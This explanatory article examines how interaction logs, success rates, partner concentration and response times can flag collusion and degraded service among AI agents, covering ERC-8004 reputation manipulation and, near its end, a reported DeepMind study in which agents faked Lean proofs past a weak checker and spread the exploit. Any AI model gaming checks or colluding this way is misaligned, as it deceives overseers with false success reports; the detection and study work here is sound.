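# Success rates, partner concentration and response times as safety signals in multi-agent systems

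## What is recorded about an agent's interactions, and how it is summarised

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. In a multi-agent system, several agents give work to one another. For example, an agent planning a trip may ask another for flight prices and pay a third to make the booking. Sometimes one company designs every role in the system. Other systems are more like a market, where agents with different owners interact without having dealt with each other before.

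A busy multi-agent system produces far more messages than its operator can read, but the operator can record who dealt with whom and summarise the record. Three statistics are easy to compute from any log: the share of an agent's interactions that succeed (its success rate), how concentrated those interactions are among a few partners (partner concentration), and the delay before replies arrive (response time). Public registries of agents already publish similar scores to help customers choose between agents.

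A safety team would like to use the same numbers to detect collusion, overreliance and degraded service early. Agents collude when they coordinate for a gain that the system's owner or the other parties did not intend and would not accept. Overreliance means depending on a partner more than its quality justifies, so that the partner's failure or bias carries over to the agent. Degraded service is work that is worse, slower or less complete than an agent normally delivers, whether for everyone or only for some partners.

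### From log entries to a graph

An interaction record is the log of one exchange between two agents. It includes at least who asked, who answered, when, and how the exchange ended.

Real logs often fall short of that minimum. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compared sixteen logging methods point by point. The methods capture an agent's own calls to models and tools well, along with their inputs and results, but capture exchanges between agents less consistently. For example, one agent's log may show a request leaving at 10:02:07 while its partner's log shows a job starting a second later. If the partner was serving thirty requesters at that moment, someone still has to work out which job belonged to which request. An identifier passed along with the request would link the two log entries,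 but not every method keeps one.

The record also depends on where it is made. Code inside an agent's own software can record its plans and stated reasons, but whoever runs the agent controls that code. A gateway between agents can record traffic from outside, but it misses most of the context. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine the two. The operator of an open market will probably have only the gateway's records. These are enough to calculate success rates, partner concentration and response times, provided somebody reports whether each exchange succeeded.

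Records are easier to analyse as a graph, with a node for each agent and an edge for each exchange. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds one for language-model agents. Its nodes are agents and tools, and every message or tool call adds a directed, timestamped edge with its content attached. It compares a graph of every path the system's design permits with a graph of the paths the agents took in an actual run, which can expose an agent that used a tool outside its role. It also assesses nodes and edges separately, because some faults lie in how two agents interact even though each looks normal, and in the hardest failures it describes, no single agent is at fault.

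The statistics can be calculated from counts alone. The weight of the edge between two agents is the number of records between them. For example, agent A has 200 interactions with five partners: 120 with the first, 40 with the second, 20 with the third and 10 with each of the other two. All later results for A are calculated from these five edges.

A system's design can fix some of these numbers in advance. In many systems, a central orchestrator agent assigns all the work. If the workers never talk to one another, they interact only with the orchestrator, so each worker's partner concentration is the highest possible. It therefore makes sense to check the graph of permitted paths before treating a small number of partners as suspicious.

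### Success rate

The success rate is the number of interactions marked successful, *s*, divided by the total, *n*. The difficulty is in deciding which interactions count as successful, and this also affects how partner concentration and response times are interpreted. Heavy use of one partner looks sensible if the partner does good work and worrying if it doesn't, and a fast reply is useful only if it is correct.

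No available way to judge whether an interaction succeeded is fully reliable. The answering agent may report on itself. The asking agent may rate the answer, which can work among strangers but fails among colluders, who can freely give each other full marks. A program may check the result, as a test suite does with code, but an agent can then pass the check without doing the task. The least demanding method is to log that the call returned without an error, which counts a prompt but wrong answer as a success.

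Open-ended tasks are even harder to judge. According to He and colleagues, a bad final output is the most visible kind of failure and also the hardest to diagnose, especially when the task has no strict ground truth. Nearly all the log-analysis methods that Wang and colleagues compared need an outside reference, such as a task specification or a policy, to judge whether a run was good or bad. The one clear exception detects agents stuck in loops by looking for repeated calls with near-identical content. Verdicts from several systems are also hard to pool, because a field named "success" can mean different things in different logs. Wang and colleagues note more generally that a common log structure does not guarantee a common meaning.

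Suppose, all the same, that a trustworthy judge has marked A's record and that 180 of the 200 interactions succeeded. The rate is 90%. With a finite record the underlying rate could be somewhat higher or lower, and the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for it:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

where $\hat p = s/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For A it runs from about 85% to 93%. The simpler interval in most introductory textbooks, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down exactly where new agents tend to be. After ten successes in ten tries it has zero width, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval for the same record runs from 72% to 100%.

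Both formulas assume that every interaction has the same chance of success and that one outcome tells nothing about the next. Agents break the assumption easily. An outage can sink fifty interactions in a row, and partners differ. A's partners differ a great deal:

| | Interactions | Successes | Rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main partner | 120 | 118 | 98.3% | 94% to 99.5% |
| Other four | 80 | 62 | 77.5% | 67% to 85% |
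| All | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Neither of the two rates lies inside the interval for the average. The 90% is a correct average of two quite different experiences, but a sixth partner would do better to expect something like 77.5%. The gap between the two groups in this record is also too large to put down to luck. If A's success did not depend on its partner, a gap at least this wide in the main partner's favour would appear in fewer than two in a million records of the same size.

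The average success rate can rise even when no partner performs better. If A increased the share of its interactions with its main partner from 60% to 80%, and every partner performed as before, its success rate would rise from 90% to 94%. An operator watching only that rate would see progress, when in fact A had become more dependent on one partner.

### Partner concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares:

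$$H=\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of the agent's interactions that went to partner *i*. It runs from 1/*K* when *K* partners have equal shares up to 1 when a single partner has everything. A's shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and their squares add up to 0.415. The inverse, 1/*H*, is the effective number of partners, which is the number of equal partners that would give the same index. For A it is 2.4, though A has five partners on paper.

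Economists apply the index to market shares, and the same formula has long been used to study diversity. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, interpreted it as the chance that two individuals drawn independently at random belong to the same group. For A, there is a 41.5% chance that two interactions drawn at random with replacement involve the same partner.

That reading also explains why short records look concentrated. Suppose an agent has 20 possible partners and picks among them blindly, with equal chances. Now draw two interactions from its record of length *n*. With probability 1/*n* the draw lands on the same interaction twice, which of course has the same partner as itself. Otherwise the two match with probability 1/*K*. Adding the two cases gives the expected index:

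$$E[H]=\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1-1/K}{n}$$

With 20 partners, the long-run value is 0.05. The formula gives 0.055 after 200 interactions, which is close enough, but 0.145 after 10. The higher value corresponds to about seven effective partners, even though the agent has no preference among the 20. An operator who flagged every index above 0.10 would flag about 93% of such agents after 10 interactions, all but the few that happened to meet ten different partners. After 200 interactions, the same rule would flag practically none.

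Simpson supplied the repair as well. Counting only pairs of different interactions, so that nothing can match itself, gives

$$\hat H=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of interactions with partner *i*. This version is right on average for any record with at least two interactions. For A it barely matters: the index moves from 0.415 to 0.412. For a newcomer it removes the bias and leaves the noise. With ten interactions and 20 equally likely partners, the corrected index averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so a single reading tells very little. A minimum record length is still a good idea.

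Blind choice among equals is an example of a null model, which describes what the statistic would look like if nothing improper were happening. A number such as 0.415 is hard to interpret without one. Simpson's note includes formulas for how much the index varies from sample to sample. Under blind choice among 20 partners, the index after 200 interactions should be about 0.055, with a standard deviation of about 0.0015. A's value is more than 200 standard deviations above that.

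But partners differ in price, quality and what they offer, so a fairer null model for A might assume that it chooses partners as other agents do. Suppose the whole system splits its business among the same five partners in the proportions 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5%. An agent choosing in those proportions would have an expected index of 0.383 after 200 interactions, with a standard deviation of about 0.028. A's index is just over one standard deviation above that expectation, so it needs no special explanation.

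The same record looks extremely improbable in one comparison and ordinary in the other because the two use different descriptions of innocent behaviour. Axelsson (1999) similarly argued, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the effectiveness of software that looks for unusual activity on computer networks cannot be judged soundly without a well-founded hypothesis about normal behaviour. Under the crowd-following model, however, A's overreliance will look normal if most agents in the system rely too heavily on the same partner.

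The index also depends on what counts as one partner. Suppose A's main partner splits itself into twelve accounts and interacts with A ten times through each. A depends on that operator as much as before, but its index falls from 0.415 to 0.085 and its effective number of partners rises to nearly twelve. Accounts that one operator runs but passes off as independent are called Sybil accounts, and no correction for sample size helps against them.

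### Response time

Response time is the timestamp of the reply minus the timestamp of the request. Delays tend to have a long tail of slow replies, so the mean is a poor summary. The median is the middle value when the delays are sorted. A high percentile describes the tail. For example, the 95th percentile is the delay that 95% of replies do not exceed.

Suppose 180 of A's requests get an answer in 2 seconds and the other 20 take 30 seconds. The mean is 4.8 seconds, which matches none of the actual delays. The median and 90th percentile are both 2 seconds, and the 95th percentile is 30 seconds. An operator who checked only the median would miss that one request in ten took fifteen times as long as the rest. If all 20 slow replies came from the four smaller partners, a quarter of A's requests to those partners were slow, so delays need to be split by partner for the same reason as success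 rates.

Estimating high percentiles requires long records. The 99th percentile of 200 delays depends on the two or three slowest, and the 99th percentile of ten delays is just the slowest one. Requests that never get an answer cause a worse problem. If the log stores a delay only when a reply arrives, and A gives up after 20 seconds, the 20 slow requests are left out of the calculation and the 95th percentile drops to 2 seconds, even though service got worse. Counting each abandoned request as a delay of at least 20 seconds avoids this.

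Wang and colleagues class latency as runtime metadata, along with token usage (a measure of how much text the model processed) and cost. These other measures help explain latency, because a slow reply may just be a long one. A partner may also pass part of the job to another agent, in which case A's waiting time includes a delay that its partner did not cause. Some logging methods link each step to the step that triggered it, so an operator can find out where the time went. Unusually fast replies are also worth checking, since an agent that approves a fifty-page contract in a tenth of a second has probably not read it.

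### Innocent causes of the same patterns

Each kind of trouble suggests a pattern to look for, and for each pattern there is an ordinary explanation.

| | Pattern it should leave | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | A few agents deal mostly with one another and succeed far more often together than with outsiders | They do complementary jobs well, or the system's designer paired them |
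| Overreliance | One partner keeps most of the business after its results worsen or a better partner appears | No other agent offers the service, or switching would cost more than the failures do |
| Degraded service | Success rates fall or the slowest replies get slower, for everyone or for certain partners | Requests got harder, traffic is heavy, or a stricter judge took over |

A's record fits the first row. It sends 60% of its business to a partner with which it almost never fails, and it fails more than a fifth of the time with everyone else. Two colluders who approve each other's work would produce this pattern. So would an agent that tried five partners, found the good one and kept using it, as its owner would want. The main partner may also be getting the easy jobs.

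More of the same statistics will not show which of these explanations is right. An operator could have an independent judge regrade a sample of the 120 interactions, or send some of the same jobs to the other four partners and compare the results. To test for overreliance, the operator would have to wait until the main partner's quality drops and see whether A moves its jobs to other partners.

### Rare offenders and many pairs

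Checks like these take time, so operators need a screen, a statistical test that picks out cases for investigation without proving wrongdoing. Two figures describe a screen's quality: the share of real cases it catches and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent agents or pairs it flags. Most of the flags can be wrong even when both figures are excellent.

Suppose that 10 agents out of 10,000 collude, and that a test catches 90% of colluders with a false-positive rate of 1%. The test flags 9 colluders and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent agents, so roughly one in twelve flags is correct.

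Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, but people tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is. His next example is a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day, of which about twenty belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that misses nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If the detector caught only 70% of the intrusive records at the same false-alarm rate, the share of genuine alarms would fall only to 58%.

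The same is true in the agent example. Catching all 10 colluders instead of 9 would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it from 8% to 47%. Accounting for innocent patterns, for instance with a better null model, therefore improves that share more than catching the last colluder does.

Even if only one flag in twelve is correct, the test is useful, because without it an investigator would have to open about a thousand cases to find one colluder. Axelsson warns that the person receiving the alarms may learn to ignore them. Suspending agents automatically because of such a flag would be wrong, since eleven of every twelve suspensions would be of innocent agents.

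If a second test with the same error rates were applied to the 109 flagged agents, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 8 colluders and 1 innocent agent would remain. Tests based on success rate and partner concentration do not have independent errors. An innocent agent that finds a good partner and stays with it will score high on both measures, so if it fails one test, it is likely to fail the other. A regrade by an outside judge comes much closer to providing independent evidence.

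Collusion involves at least two agents, so checking for it means testing pairs, which produces more false positives than testing agents individually. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. A test with a 1% false-positive rate, run on every pair, would flag nearly 5,000 innocent ones. To keep the chance of any false flag across all the pairs below 5%, the operator would have to set the false-positive rate for each pair at about one in ten million.

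A's record would not meet that standard. When A was the only agent under examination, the gap between its main partner and the rest looked decisive, because the odds of it arising by chance were less than two in a million. But among half a million pairs with records as long as A's, about one innocent pair should show a gap that wide by chance.

The operator can reduce the number of false flags by testing only pairs that have dealt with each other. If each of the thousand agents has five partners, that leaves 2,500 pairs and about 25 false flags at the 1% rate, which is few enough to review. But this can miss agents that collude by staying apart. Two agents that have agreed not to compete for the same customers may never exchange a logged message, in which case the graph has no edge between them and the pair is not tested.

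## Public success rates and response times: the ERC-8004 registry

All the checks so far assume an operator who has the log. A customer choosing among strangers' agents has no log and must rely on what other people publish about those agents. ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing such information on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single party can quietly edit. It went live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 registered agents on three blockchains by 13 May.

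### How the registry works

The standard has three parts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where customers can reach it. The Reputation Registry holds feedback. Anyone with a wallet can rate any agent except one that the same wallet owns or operates. A wallet is an account that its holder controls with a secret key, and creating one is free. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, for example by a validator that runs the job again. It would be the most useful part for spotting bad work if the validator's test had no loopholes, but by May nobody had put it into service on any of the three blockchains. Taiko, a blockchain project, announced no date for it and described its specification as unfinished.

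A feedback record consists of a number and up to two tags that tell readers what the number measures. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, which explains the format to developers, includes these examples:

| Tag | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `starred` | Quality rating out of 100 | 87 |
| `reachable` | Whether the agent's address responds | 1 (yes) |
| `uptime` | Share of time in service | 99.77% |
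| `successRate` | Share of requests that succeeded | 89% |
| `responseTime` | Response time in milliseconds | 560 |
| `revenues` | Cumulative revenue | $560 |

Each number is a summary that someone else calculated, and the main fields don't show how. A `successRate` of 89 could come from 8 successes in 9 requests, with a Wilson interval of 57% to 98%, or from 8,900 in 10,000, with an interval of 88.4% to 89.6%. The guide suggests publishing `responseTime` as an average, which hides a tail of slow replies. Reviewers can optionally attach a file with more detail.

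Customers choose how to combine the records. The contract, the blockchain program that holds the feedback, has a function that returns an average for the reviewers and tag the caller specifies. SATI expects most people to rely on reviewers they already trust. For example, a monitoring company could probe thousands of agents every week and publish their success rates and delays, and customers could ignore everyone else's ratings.

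The registry offers little evidence about how agents treat one another. According to the network analysis *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, most feedback comes from ordinary wallets, and agents rarely rate other agents. An analyst can measure from the registry what share of an agent's ratings comes from a few reviewers, but not what share of its business goes to a few partners.

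### The data and the four conditions

Xiong and colleagues collected every event in the Identity and Reputation Registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files that the records link to, calculated the transaction fees, and collected payments made through x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web request when making it.

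| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders, so the size of the registry says little about how many agents are at work.

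Xiong and colleagues argue that an average score is trustworthy only if it meets four conditions, and they judge that the registry meets none of them. The numbers being averaged must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few hostile inputs must not be able to change the average much, each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it could earn.

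### Different scales under one name

Developers can invent their own tags, and the contract enforces no scale, so an average across all tags is meaningless. For example, if an agent has two records, a `successRate` of 89 and a `responseTime` of 560 milliseconds, their average is 324.5. If the agent becomes ten times slower, the average rises to 2,844.5, and an operator watching this number would mistake the slowdown for an improvement.

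Choosing a single tag avoids that mistake, but reviewers use the same tag differently. Xiong and colleagues found 19 records on Ethereum under the tag `review`. The median rating was 4, yet a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers had rated out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could mean very good or terrible. The tag `reachable` should contain only 0 or 1, but it had values as high as 65. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures.

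Few of the most common tags concern success or speed. On BNB Smart Chain they include `personality` and `knowledge`, and on Base they are mostly about risk. For 159 agents with feedback on both networks, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.05). This is weaker evidence of bad ratings than it looks, because nearly all of those agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves few differences to correlate, and reviewers on the two networks were often rating different qualities.

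### How one record can move a mean

Suppose an agent has *n* records with mean *m*, so that they add up to *nm*. One more record with value *v* changes the mean to

$$\frac{nm+v}{n+1}$$

An attacker who wants the mean to be *τ* sets this expression equal to *τ* and solves for *v*:

$$v=(n+1)\tau-nm$$

For example, if four customers rate an agent 85, 90, 90 and 95, its mean rating is 90. A rival can lower the mean to 20 by adding a single record with the value 5 × 20 − 4 × 90 = −260. The same formula also works for raising a mean. An agent with four ratings averaging 40 can reach 95 with one record of 315.

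An attacker can offset additional honest ratings by submitting a more extreme number. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and one record of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so an agent would need at least 10³⁶ ratings to prevent a single record from doing this.

Capping every value at 100 stops the extreme record, but the attacker can post several records at the cap. With *k* ratings of 100 added, the mean reaches *τ* once *nm* + 100*k* is at least (*n* + *k*)*τ*, so the number needed is

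$$k=\left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 needs 10 perfect ratings to reach 90. Damage is cheaper. If the 20 ratings average 95, two zeros are enough to bring the mean down to 86, below the same threshold. A high threshold leaves little room above it for fake praise to work with and a lot of room below it for fake complaints.

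Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to tags that looked like ratings from 0 to 100 and had at least ten records. To reach a threshold of 90, the median agent on each blockchain needed one more perfect rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. These agents' scores are easy to change partly because they are based on so few ratings. Agents with any feedback averaged 2.0 records on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base.

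### What a median would and wouldn't fix

A single extreme record has little effect on a median. For example, adding −260 to the ratings 85, 90, 90 and 95 leaves the median at 90. An attacker has to supply about half of all records to fully control the median.

An attacker can control the median by submitting more fake ratings than there are honest ones, which is still affordable when each record costs a fraction of a cent. Five zeros would outnumber four honest ratings and reduce the median to 0. Even for the agent with 1,552 ratings, an attacker would need only 1,553 fakes, which would cost about $4 at the typical fee on Base. If most of an agent's ratings are already fake, the median reflects the fakes.

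For success rates, a median can be worse than a mean. If each record marks one interaction as 1 for success or 0 for failure, the median is 1 for every agent that succeeds more than half the time, whether it fails 1% or 40% of the time. A mean is the right summary for such records, and their values need to be capped at 1. A median also doesn't solve the problem of mixed scales. The median of 4 under `review` is calculated correctly, but from values that should not have been combined.

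### Ratings without evidence of an interaction

The contract doesn't check whether a reviewer has ever dealt with the agent. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a record from the day after the launch on Ethereum. The reviewer gave an agent a score of 80 and commented that the way "they've standardized agent interactions" would change the industry. The record has no tags and doesn't mention a task or include a payment.

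Xiong and colleagues looked for a payment proof or a reference to a task in the files attached to feedback records, and found neither for 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. Nobody verifies the proofs that do exist, so reviewers can type anything into the field. The researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses for payments in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

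Missing payment evidence doesn't prove that a rating is fake, because the customer may have paid another way or used a free service. A monitoring company that routinely probes agents, as SATI suggests, could fail the payment test and still publish better data than most customers. The poor quality of many rated agents is harder to explain innocently. About 41% of the agents with feedback on Base (11,800 of 28,592) had no link to a registration file at the end of the study, so the registry gave customers no way to reach the service they were supposedly rating.

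### The price of a better score

Posting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needed one perfect rating to reach 90, so these are also the median costs of pushing an agent past that threshold.

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a rating on Base with the payments agents had received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. The comparison is rough because the total leaves out payments into shared wallets and through escrow, so agents may have earned more, and because an attacker gains only the extra business that a better score brings. The researchers also did not trace any customer's loss to a manipulated score. Still, at these prices, very little extra business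 would cover the cost of the manipulation.

### One reviewer, many ratings

The plain mean weights every record equally, so a reviewer who posts more records has more influence. Suppose four customers each rate an agent 90 once, and an attacker rates it 0 six times from a single wallet. The mean of the ten records is 36, and the median is 0. If each wallet gets one vote, the mean is 72 and the median is 90. Limiting each wallet to one vote therefore counters this attack, but it doesn't help if the attacker posts the six zeros from six different wallets.

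On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. This could be legitimate monitoring, since a monitor that tested the agent every two hours would have written 1,188 ratings over the 99 days that the records on Base cover. Repeated ratings show that one wallet has a large influence over the score, but an analyst would have to look at what the ratings contain to learn whether that influence is improper. A real monitor's results should vary when the agent has an outage, and other people's tests should roughly agree with them.

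Some groups of wallets on the registry look much less like monitors. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded from the same source wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of those records gave a score of 70. These reviewers account for about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 records about three agents, nearly all with a score of 100.

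On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. Each wallet rated each agent only once, so a check for repeated ratings would miss the group. Comparing the wallets' histories reveals it, because 79 of the 80 made no transactions after their ten ratings, and 56 had made exactly eight before them.

### Finding Sybil accounts by their funding

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for posting feedback, and the ledger records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil accounts. They recorded each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's own first funder, and so on. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.

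The method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. When the researchers removed all the feedback from flagged reviewers, many agents had nothing left:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

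The researchers compared flagged and unflagged feedback for agents that had received both. Flagged feedback had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and it made almost no difference on Base. If all the flagged reviewers were promoting their own agents, their ratings should have raised scores on every chain. Much of the activity in the two larger datasets looks more like automated rating of any listed agent.

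Shared funding can have innocent causes. People often get their first currency from an exchange, and exchanges commonly pay withdrawals for thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. The method ignores funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange's payout wallet usually isn't one. A platform that gives new users a little currency would also link them. Following the chain back through several funders makes such accidental links more likely. The method can also miss real groups. An attacker could fund each wallet by a different route. The 80 wallets on Base got their money through a smart contract, which the method ignores, and Xiong and colleagues found that group with a separate analysis.

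The flag's false-positive rate is unknown because no independent list of honest reviewers exists to test it against. If the method wrongly flagged half of all honest reviewers, at least 81% of reviewers on Base would still have to be Sybil accounts to produce the observed figure, compared with at least 47% on Ethereum and 18% on BNB Smart Chain. The claim about Base could therefore hold even if the flag were quite inaccurate, though not if it flagged nearly everybody. For BNB Smart Chain, the records of the 20 linked reviewers are better evidence than the overall percentage. Similar funding and similar behaviour together are much stronger evidence than similar funding alone, and the same applies when one operator places several bids under different names.

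### Whether anyone should have trusted the mean

The designers of ERC-8004 can reply that they never offered the plain average as a trust score. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an earlier draft of the standard, warned that Sybil accounts could inflate the reputation of fake agents. The designers expected other people to build reputation systems for the reviewers themselves. The deployed contract calculates an average only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers, and the caller can also restrict it to one tag.

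Xiong and colleagues answer that these defences don't yet work. The systems for judging reviewers have not appeared, filtering by tag can't fix inconsistent scales, and outside services that calculate better scores still start from the same unsupported feedback. A caller can also meet the requirement to name reviewers without choosing any, by asking the contract for everyone who has rated the agent and passing the whole list back.

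The defence is sound for a customer who already trusts a monitor and reads only that monitor's `successRate` records, because ten thousand fake wallets would then make no difference. But that trust comes from the customer's knowledge of the monitor, and the registry is only a convenient place to publish the results. The standard's stated purpose was to help agents deal with each other without prior trust, and for customers who have none, Xiong and colleagues have the better argument.

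Services that calculate scores from the registry have fixed the easier problems. QuickNode, a company that runs a website for browsing the registry, accepts only certain tags for its feedback score and discards any value outside the range from 0 to 100. This prevents a single extreme record from distorting the score, but it also discards almost all realistic response times in milliseconds, so the score loses information about slow service. QuickNode calculates a separate score for resistance to Sybil accounts.

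### Proposed repairs

Earlier drafts of the standard had stricter rules than the deployed version. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted the customer's task. The later draft kept that requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Together, these rules would have stopped a stranger from ruining a rival's score with one enormous negative number. They would not have stopped an operator from authorising its own fake customers, and an agent could have refused to authorise customers it expected to complain. The deployed version dropped both rules, which made it possible to publish revenues and response times in the same format and let independent monitors rate agents without permission.

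Xiong and colleagues disclosed their findings to the Ethereum team and recommended changes for the next revision. The changes would define a unit and range for each tag, replace the plain mean with a median or trimmed mean (which leaves out the most extreme values), and limit each reviewer's influence. Reviewers with the same funder would share one limit. Feedback would have to refer to a real payment or task, and influencing a score would cost more when more money depended on that score.

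In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on a forum for Ethereum developers, the builder of a system called AgentBond similarly suggested that agents should deposit money before accepting work and lose it if they fail. AgentBond would calculate reputation from completed payments, lost deposits and disputes instead of opinions. Its builder claims that nobody can fake such a record because every event is on the blockchain, but an operator who controls both the customer and the agent can pay itself for imaginary jobs and lose only the fees.

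*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) limits how much money honest customers can lose to dishonest sellers, instead of identifying which ratings are real.

AgentValve represents trust as a network of credit limits. If A gives B a limit of $10, payments relying on A's trust in B can't total more than $10 at any one time. A customer can pay a stranger only if a chain of such limits connects them and has enough credit left for the payment. When a payment goes through, the contract reserves that amount along the chain. Positive or neutral feedback from the customer releases it, while negative feedback uses it up permanently.

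Suppose two honest agents have each given a limit of $10 to members of a dishonest group. Every payment from the honest side to that group must pass through one of these two links, so honest customers can have at most $20 at risk. The group can create thousands of new wallets, give them all perfect ratings and send money among them, but this adds no link from the honest side. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts, Zhang and colleagues found that exposure stayed within the limit.

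Dishonest customers can also attack the system by buying from honest sellers and then complaining to use up the network's limits. AgentValve restricts this by capping the number of links in a chain. With a cap of four links, each dollar attackers pay honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of credit between honest agents.

The guarantee depends on the first credit limits coming from a set of honest agents, which Zhang and colleagues assume exists. A seller can still behave well until customers have extended it a lot of credit, then cheat them of all of it. The tests used synthetic payments and a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, so nobody has yet seen how attackers would respond in a live market. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. That would be reasonable for a $50 job but steep for the smallest agents on Base, where half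 of the agents with traceable payments had received no more than $0.70 in total.

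## Success through cheating: DeepMind's hundred mathematics agents

Ratings on the ERC-8004 registry are easy to fake because nobody checks whether the job took place. In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that agents had also got fake work past an automatic checker, which should be harder to fool because it examines every piece of work. The agents raised their recorded success rate to 100%. The paper is *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues. Press accounts of the study agree on its main times and counts.

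### The experiment

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives the fullest account. The researchers ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's language models, and gave each agent a mathematical specialty and its own isolated computing environment. The agents had to prove 71 statements written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that the statements ranged from simple problems and classical theorems to unproved conjectures.

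Agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library. When the checker accepted a proof, the system copied it into the library and closed the problem to everyone else. Agents could also send bug reports and complaints to the organisers, but nobody read these during the run.

The instructions banned cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit, but the only enforcement was the checker, which *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes as lightweight. It searched for forbidden keywords, compared the file with a template and confirmed that Lean could process it. It did not fully check that the finished proof established the statement the organisers intended.

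### How the cheat spread

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 of the 71 problems. An agent named prover-theta then got stuck and found a way to change what a problem meant without changing its visible text, which made hard problems trivial to prove. The checker accepted its fake proofs, and the system copied them into the library. Other agents browsing there for techniques worked out the method, and some passed it on in private messages. By 12:43 the checker had accepted proofs of all 34 remaining problems. According to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, many of the fakes were a single line long. One of them was a fake proof of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

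The 14 cheaters in the headlines include nine agents that used the flaw without hesitation and five that refused at first but later joined in. 24 agents refused to cheat and protested, and the remaining 62 never noticed. The technology site tbreak reproduces the paper's chart with the same shares.

The five agents that turned to cheating saw fake proofs pass without penalty, and one wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". The rule that closed a problem once it was solved added pressure, because an honest agent's problem could close while it was halfway through a real proof.

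The 14% figure understates how willing the agents were to cheat, because 62 of them didn't know about the flaw. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 (37%) used it.

### What the success table would have shown

An operator who saw only the checker's results would have thought that the swarm was getting better:

| | 11:18 to 12:15 | The next 27 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs accepted | 37 | 34 |
| Honest proofs among them | 37 | 0 |
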